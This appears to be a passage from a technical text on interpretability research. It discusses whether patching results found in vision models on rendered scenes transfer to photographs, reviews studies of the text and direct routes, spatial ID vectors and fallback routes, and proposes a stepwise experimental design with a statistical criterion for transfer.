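Patching between two rendered scenes shows how a model processes rendered scenes, but people mostly use vision models on photographs. A researcher who has found where a model represents the colour of a rendered cube will therefore want to know whether it represents the colour of a real mug in the same place. The difference between rendered images and photographs is called the *domain gap*. It has three parts, and published tests rarely change only one of them.

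### Three kinds of gap

Rendered scenes differ from photographs most obviously in appearance. A rendered cube has smooth faces, sharp edges and even light, whereas a photographed mug has scratches, grain and a slightly blurred rim.

Rendered scenes and photographs also differ in content. A typical rendered scene has two or three objects on an empty floor, while a photograph of a kitchen may show forty, some half hidden and some very similar to the one in the question. *Distractors* are objects that have nothing to do with the question but could be confused with the right one. Content can vary separately from appearance. For example, an unrealistic image of flat shapes on a white canvas can be cluttered if it has ten of them, while a photograph may show only one cube on a white table.

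The third part of the gap depends on the model's training. A pretrained model tested without fine-tuning has the full gap, because scenes of plain solids were probably a small part of its training data. Fine-tuning on rendered scenes removes the gap for those scenes, but it may also create the mechanism that the researcher then finds. Huang and Chang's counting ViT has this problem, and so does the stone-counting model, which never saw a photograph. The VLMs that Hasani and colleagues patched don't have this problem.

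Lepori and colleagues trained five pretrained ViTs and one untrained ViT on the same drawings of coloured shapes. The order of attention described earlier, first within objects and then between them, appeared clearly only in CLIP and DINOv2, the two with the most pretraining images. A ViT pretrained on ImageNet showed it loosely, and the other three did not. This is some evidence that pretraining, and not only the drawings, influenced how the models compared shapes. It doesn't show that CLIP compared objects this way before fine-tuning, or that it does so in photographs.

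A cleaner approach is to freeze the pretrained weights and train only a small classifier on the model's output. Any mechanism then found inside the model by patching must have existed before the classifier was trained. The classifier may be less accurate than a fully fine-tuned model, but this is often acceptable.

To show that a mechanism transfers from renders to photographs, the researcher has to run the patch on both kinds of image. Comparing accuracy isn't enough, because a model can reach the same accuracy in different ways. For example, when Salazar and colleagues blocked Qwen3-VL-4B's usual route to the answer, the model still correctly named the shapes they had drawn.

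### Two routes to the answer

Salazar and colleagues ran the same patches on drawings and photographs, and theirs is the clearest example of a result that changes between the two. Besides the questions about identity and relations described earlier, they asked Qwen3-VL-4B where an object was in the image. The answer can reach the last token directly from the image tokens (the *direct route*) or through the question's text tokens (the *text route*).

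To find out which route the model uses, the researchers overwrote the text tokens at every layer with those from the other image of the pair and recorded which image the answer matched.

The drawn pairs changed one thing, such as the position of a shape. For the two questions about place, each natural pair was a photograph and its horizontal flip. Flipping keeps the objects, textures and clutter the same and doesn't require an image editor. But it can't provide pairs for "above" and "below", or for what an object is, because it changes neither an object's height in the picture nor its identity.

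| Question | Answers that followed the text tokens, drawn shapes | Same, natural set |
|---|---|---|
| What is the object? | 0% of 200 pairs | 3.3% of 61 pairs |
| Where is it in relation to another object? | 98.0% of 200 pairs | 91.4% of 959 pairs |
| Where is it in the image? | 0% of 200 pairs | 89.9% of 1,770 pairs |

The findings for identity and relations also hold for photographs, although 61 pairs is a small sample for identity. But the model uses the direct route to locate a drawn shape and the text route to locate an object in a photograph. Patching only the drawings would therefore have led to the wrong conclusion about location for about nine photographs in ten.

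The difference between drawings and photographs held when Salazar and colleagues reworded the question in three ways. The share for drawings stayed at 0%, and the share for photographs stayed between 84% and 94%. In the 8B and 32B versions of the model, the share was 0% for drawings and 85% and 94%, respectively, for photographs. InternVL3.5-4B also changed routes between drawings and photographs. However, LLaVA-1.5-7B used the text route for location in both, so the size of the gap depends on the model as well as the images.

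### What differed besides realism

The drawings and photographs differed in several ways besides realism, so realism may not be what causes the switch to the text route. Some of these other differences are easier to rule out than others.

The photographs that Salazar and colleagues patched were not particularly hard for the model, although it generally located objects far less reliably in photographs than in drawings. The pairs came from the "left" and "right" questions, which the model answered correctly 95% of the time for COCO and 97% for Visual Genome, another collection of photographs. About 93% of the flipped pairs passed the check that the model answers both images correctly.

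The set of directions also differed, since a drawn shape could be at the top, bottom, left or right. This affected the model's answers, although its accuracy was perfect when the researchers scored only the four permitted words. Among all words, the model's first choice was "left" for 108 drawings, "right" for 108 and "center" for the other 184, but never "top" or "bottom". The extra directions can't explain the result, though, because none of the 200 answers followed the text tokens, including those for left–right pairs.

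The remaining differences are harder to dismiss. Each drawing for this question contained a single shape on a white background, so the model could answer correctly by finding anything that wasn't white. In a photograph, it has to identify which object the question is about. Salazar and colleagues suggest that this extra step may be the reason for the text route. If they are right, the gap comes from what the images contain, and adding enough distractors to the drawings would close it. But the photographs also have textured backgrounds, shading and familiar objects, any of which could matter.

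None of the experiments in their appendices varies realism alone. The natural set for relations comes closest, because about a fifth of its pairs are CLEVR renders and it also includes photographs of two objects in a simple arrangement. The model used the text route in every part of this set, as it did for relations between flat shapes, so there was no difference between the two for realism to explain. The location question has no such intermediate images.

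A useful first test could reuse the drawings for the relation question, which contain a second shape in the centre. One could show the model these drawings, ask where the outer shape is in the image, and patch the text tokens as before. The only change from the original drawings would be the distractor. If the answers now followed the text tokens, content would explain at least part of the gap. If they didn't, one distractor might be too few. The next version could copy the layout of a COCO photograph by drawing a coloured shape wherever the annotations mark an object, which would keep roughly the same clutter but remove the textures.

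### Fallback routes

The choice of intervention can make a model seem to process drawings and photographs differently when it doesn't. Salazar and colleagues showed this by replacing the image with random pixels and overwriting the text tokens at every layer with those from a run on the intact image. The overwritten tokens were then the model's only source of information about the picture. The model answered correctly for all the drawings, about 95% of the natural images in the questions about relations and location, and 82% of the photographs in the question about identity.

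In the ordinary patches between two photographs, however, only 2 of 61 answers about identity followed the text tokens. Evidently, the text tokens contain the object's identity in both experiments, but the model uses them only when the image tokens contain no better information. Salazar and colleagues call this a fallback route.

The intervention has to be the same for rendered images and photographs. Photographs are hard to pair, so a researcher might patch between rendered pairs but use noise for the photographs. The rendered pairs would then show the direct route, and the noised photographs would show the text route. This difference could be mistaken for a domain gap, even though adding noise to the rendered images would also show the text route.

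Blocking attention can also activate a fallback, as described earlier. When Salazar and colleagues stopped the question's text tokens from attending to the image, accuracy on location fell by 18 percentage points for photographs and not at all for drawings, which agrees with the patching results. But accuracy on relations between drawn shapes fell by only 10.5 points, even though 98% of those answers had followed the text tokens. The researchers think such effects explain why earlier studies, which mostly blocked attention, disagreed about the route.

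### Vectors from renders, answers about photographs

A stricter test of transfer uses something found in rendered images, unchanged, to alter the model's answers about photographs. Kang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Linear Mechanisms for Spatiotemporal Reasoning in Vision Language Models*, did this with location. They hypothesised that when a VLM processes "Is the bottle to the left or right of the plant?", it adds a vector to the word "bottle" that marks where the bottle is in the picture. They call this vector a *spatial ID*. It resembles the position IDs of Assouel and colleagues, but is attached to a word in the question.

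To estimate the spatial IDs, they pasted rendered Objaverse objects onto random photographs, in a grid of four columns and four rows. Let a(o, i, j) be the activation at the word for object o, at a chosen layer, when the object is in column i and row j. The spatial ID for this object and place is

ID(o, i, j) = a(o, i, j) − the average of a(o, ·, ·) over all 16 places

The subtraction removes the part of the word's activation that doesn't depend on the object's position. Averaging over many objects then removes most of what is specific to each one. *Linear Mechanisms for Spatiotemporal Reasoning in Vision Language Models* used 90 pairs of objects in four sizes, according to its appendix. Two objects can occupy the grid in 16 × 15 = 240 ways, which gives 90 × 4 × 240 = 86,400 images.

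They then asked questions about COCO photographs and changed the activation of the object's word to

a′ = a + ID(i, j) − ID(mirror image of i, j)

which should move the object to the other side as far as the rest of the model is concerned. Across eleven VLMs, the median share of answers that flipped between "left" and "right" was about 64%, compared with 29.5% for random vectors of the same length. (The paper gives the median as 64.4% in one place and 64.6% in another.)

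This is good evidence of transfer, because vectors taken from the rendered objects caused the predicted change in answers about photographs. Kang and colleagues also ran a separate experiment that supports it, patching between mirrored COCO photographs without renders. Copying only the object words changed the answer in a narrow band of middle layers, where the spatial IDs also had their greatest effect. This result also agrees with Salazar and colleagues' finding that relations take the text route.

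However, the 64% figure is probably too high. For each model, the researchers reported the three layers with the strongest effect, and used the same layers for the random vectors. This favors spatial IDs, because the layers were chosen where spatial IDs happened to do well. Choosing the layers on half of the photographs and reporting results on the other half would fix this.

The edit was also very strong, because the researchers scaled each spatial ID to five times the length of the word's own activation. They argue that subtracting the opposite ID roughly restores the normal length, but this would work only if the two IDs pointed in almost the same direction. If they are at right angles, the vector added to the word is about seven times (5√2) as long as the activation. The result therefore has the same limitation as the doubled edit in the work on position IDs. The random vectors show that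 strength alone can flip many answers, though far fewer than the spatial IDs do.

The transfer was also uneven across models. In a further experiment, the IDs flipped 81% and 72% of answers in two Qwen models but only 46% and 48% in two LLaVA models. Adding the same IDs to the words "left" and "right" in the question had less effect in all four, which supports the claim that the object's word is the important place.

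The backgrounds were already photographs, so this experiment doesn't show that vectors estimated from scenes with a bare CLEVR floor would work as well. Repeating the estimate with plain backgrounds would be easy and would show whether the photographic background matters.

The renders also limited what the researchers could find. In LLaVA-1.5-7B, IDs that moved an object up or down the picture also changed whether the model placed it in front of or behind another object. Kang and colleagues suggest that VLMs represent space as a flat grid and have to infer depth from it. But their rendered objects were arranged on a flat grid, and no picture placed one object behind another on a common floor, so the method could not find a separate vector for depth. The model may have learned to connect height with depth from photographs, where objects higher in the picture are often farther away. The paper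 contradicts itself about whether "above" goes with "front" or with "behind", which makes the result harder to interpret. A CLEVR-style scene, in which objects can move towards or away from the camera, would be a better source of IDs for testing this.

In the same study, vectors for time, estimated from eight-frame videos of rendered objects, also moved a video model's answers about real videos towards "before" or "after" as predicted. Fine-tuning a small Qwen model on rendered objects raised its accuracy on COCO photographs from 77% to 85%, or to 91% when the researchers also rewarded it for forming the expected spatial IDs. Training on renders thus helps with photographs, although better accuracy alone doesn't show that the model uses the same mechanism for both.

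### Photorealistic scenes

Assouel and colleagues tested a different kind of transfer, from flat shapes to photorealistic scenes. They found heads with flat shapes, then used those heads to edit position IDs in 200 scenes from the PUG environment. Each scene showed two animals on a beach, in a salt desert or in a museum, and each animal was a camel, dolphin or elephant in green, red or white. The success rates of over 79% reported earlier come from this test, so the heads also have the predicted causal effect in scenes with shadows, perspective and detailed backgrounds.

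The researchers tuned the strength of the edit and the number of heads on these same scenes, so only the ranking of the heads transferred unchanged. Editing the same number of randomly chosen heads over the same range of strengths would show how much of the success depends on that ranking. The scenes are also much closer to ordinary photographs in appearance but hardly closer in content, since each still contains only two animals with different colours.

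An appendix extends the test to COCO photographs, where nobody knows in advance which position ID the model gives each object. Assouel and colleagues therefore had the model list the objects in each photograph. They averaged the output of the selection heads just before the model named the first object to estimate that object's ID. In other photographs, they inserted this average just before the model named the second object. They predicted that the model would name the first object again.

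They report the success rates of this test for five models, but only in a chart. The test is causal and uses real photographs, but it may not test position. The first object on the list could be anywhere in the picture, so averaging over many photographs should remove most of the information about its location and leave whatever first-named objects have in common. Those objects may tend to be large and central, or the vector may just mark the first item on a list. To separate these explanations, one could group the photographs by where the first object is, estimate an ID for each group, and check whether the model names the object in that place even when it wasn't first on the list.

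Lepori and colleagues also moved from flat shapes to realistic scenes, but they did not do patching on the latter. They rendered 1,024 Blender images of two objects on a table in a sunlit room, varying the textures and camera angles, rotating each object at random, and partly hiding some objects. The ViTs had learned to judge "same" or "different" only from flat shapes. CLIP judged 93.9% of the Blender images correctly. DINOv2 fell from 99.5% on flat shapes to 48%, slightly below chance, and the other four models were also close to chance.

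In CLIP, attention within and between objects peaked at the same layers as with the flat shapes. The researchers conclude that their findings generalise to realistic images. But DINOv2 showed a similar order of attention on the Blender images while performing no better than chance. A similar attention pattern therefore can't show that a model compares colours and shapes in the same way as it did with the flat shapes. Attention weights show which tokens a head draws on, but not what information it takes from them.

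The missing experiment would use, unchanged, the colour and shape directions that Lepori and colleagues learned with DAS. One could render two identical Blender objects, change the surface colour of one, and copy the colour part of one object's activations to the other's. If CLIP then answered "same", the directions found with flat shapes would have the same causal effect in a realistic scene. Running the test on DINOv2 might also show whether it fails to represent the objects' colours or fails to compare them.

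### An older dispute about artificial images

Neuroscientists have long argued about the same problem. Much of what they know about early vision comes from showing animals bars, spots and striped patterns. In 2005, *Nature Neuroscience* published opposing essays on whether this was still a good approach.

Gidon Felsen and Yang Dan argued in *A natural approach to studying vision* that natural stimuli are vital for understanding how the brain handles real scenes, and that simple stimuli may not be enough. If a neuron's response to a whole scene isn't the sum of its responses to simple parts, experiments on the parts can miss how the neuron behaves in ordinary life.

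Nicole Rust and Anthony Movshon took the other side in *In praise of artifice*, arguing that researchers should build models with carefully designed stimuli and then test those models on natural images. They agreed that a good theory must predict responses to natural scenes, but considered photographs too difficult to use for exploration.

Patching gives both essays some support. The result for the location question supports Felsen and Dan, because testing more single shapes on white would never have revealed the route that Qwen3-VL uses for photographs. Kang and colleagues estimated spatial IDs under controlled conditions and then tested them on photographs, which supports Rust and Movshon. Estimating the IDs from photographs alone would have been much harder, because nobody can place the same bottle in all sixteen positions in the same real kitchen.

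I would give Rust and Movshon's order of work the advantage for patching, as long as the test on photographs really takes place.

### Changing one thing at a time

A direct jump from flat shapes to photographs can show that a result fails to transfer, but not why. A series of intermediate images can narrow down the reason. For the location of an object, it could look like this:

| Step | Image | What is new |
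|---|---|---|
| 1 | One flat shape on white | Nothing; this is the baseline |
| 2 | The same shape among several others | Distractors |
| 3 | The same shapes over a photograph of grass, sand or a wall | Photographic background |
| 4 | Solid objects in a photorealistic scene with the same layout | Shading, shadows and perspective |
| 5 | Flipped photographs | Real objects in their usual surroundings |

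The background in step 3 should contain no objects, since these would be additional distractors. The question, the permitted answers and the tokens to copy should stay the same throughout. Steps 1 to 4 can all use the same layouts. The researcher can then compare only the layouts that the model solves in all four, so that a change in the result doesn't come from different scenes passing the accuracy check. For step 5, the researcher can at least use the annotations of a photograph collection to find pictures with a similar number of objects of similar size.

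The series can't show whether a factor works alone or only in combination with earlier ones. If the text route appears at step 3, the background may have caused it alone or only together with the distractors. Running the background with a single shape tests the remaining combination of the two factors and distinguishes these cases.

The criterion for transfer has to be fixed before anyone looks at the later steps, because almost any result can seem similar enough afterwards. For the share of answers that follow the text tokens, one might decide that a change of less than 20 percentage points counts as transfer. The number of pairs has to be large enough for this margin. With n separate pairs in each of two steps, the uncertainty of the difference between the shares, at the 95% level, is at most about

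1.96 × √(0.5 / n)

which is 10 points for 200 pairs and 31 points for 20. With 20 pairs, a researcher could easily find no significant difference between two steps that differ by 25 points, and wrongly report that the result transfers. The whole range of uncertainty should lie inside the margin. With 200 pairs and a margin of 20 points, the observed change therefore has to be below about 10.

The researcher should choose the heads, vectors or DAS directions on the baseline images, along with settings such as the layers and the strength of the edit, and then leave them all unchanged. Each step needs its own control, such as random heads or random vectors of the same length, because a strong disturbance may flip more answers in cluttered scenes. A suitable criterion is that the intervention keeps at least half of its advantage over the control.

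If the effect disappears at some step, it may have moved to other layers, and repeating the patch at every layer will show whether it has. A result such as "the colour reaches the last token four layers later in photographs" is worth reporting as a new finding, but it needs to be confirmed on fresh images and does not count as a successful transfer.

For attributes other than left and right, the natural pair in step 5 has to come from an image editor, so a patch may also fail because of a flaw in the edit. The researcher can check the editor on the rendered scenes from step 4, which have exact counterfactuals. This involves using the editor to recolour an object in a rendered image, patching with the edited version, and comparing the result with a patch from the properly rendered counterfactual. If the results differ, the edit differs from the exact counterfactual in a way that affects the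 model, and photographs edited this way aren't yet a fair test.
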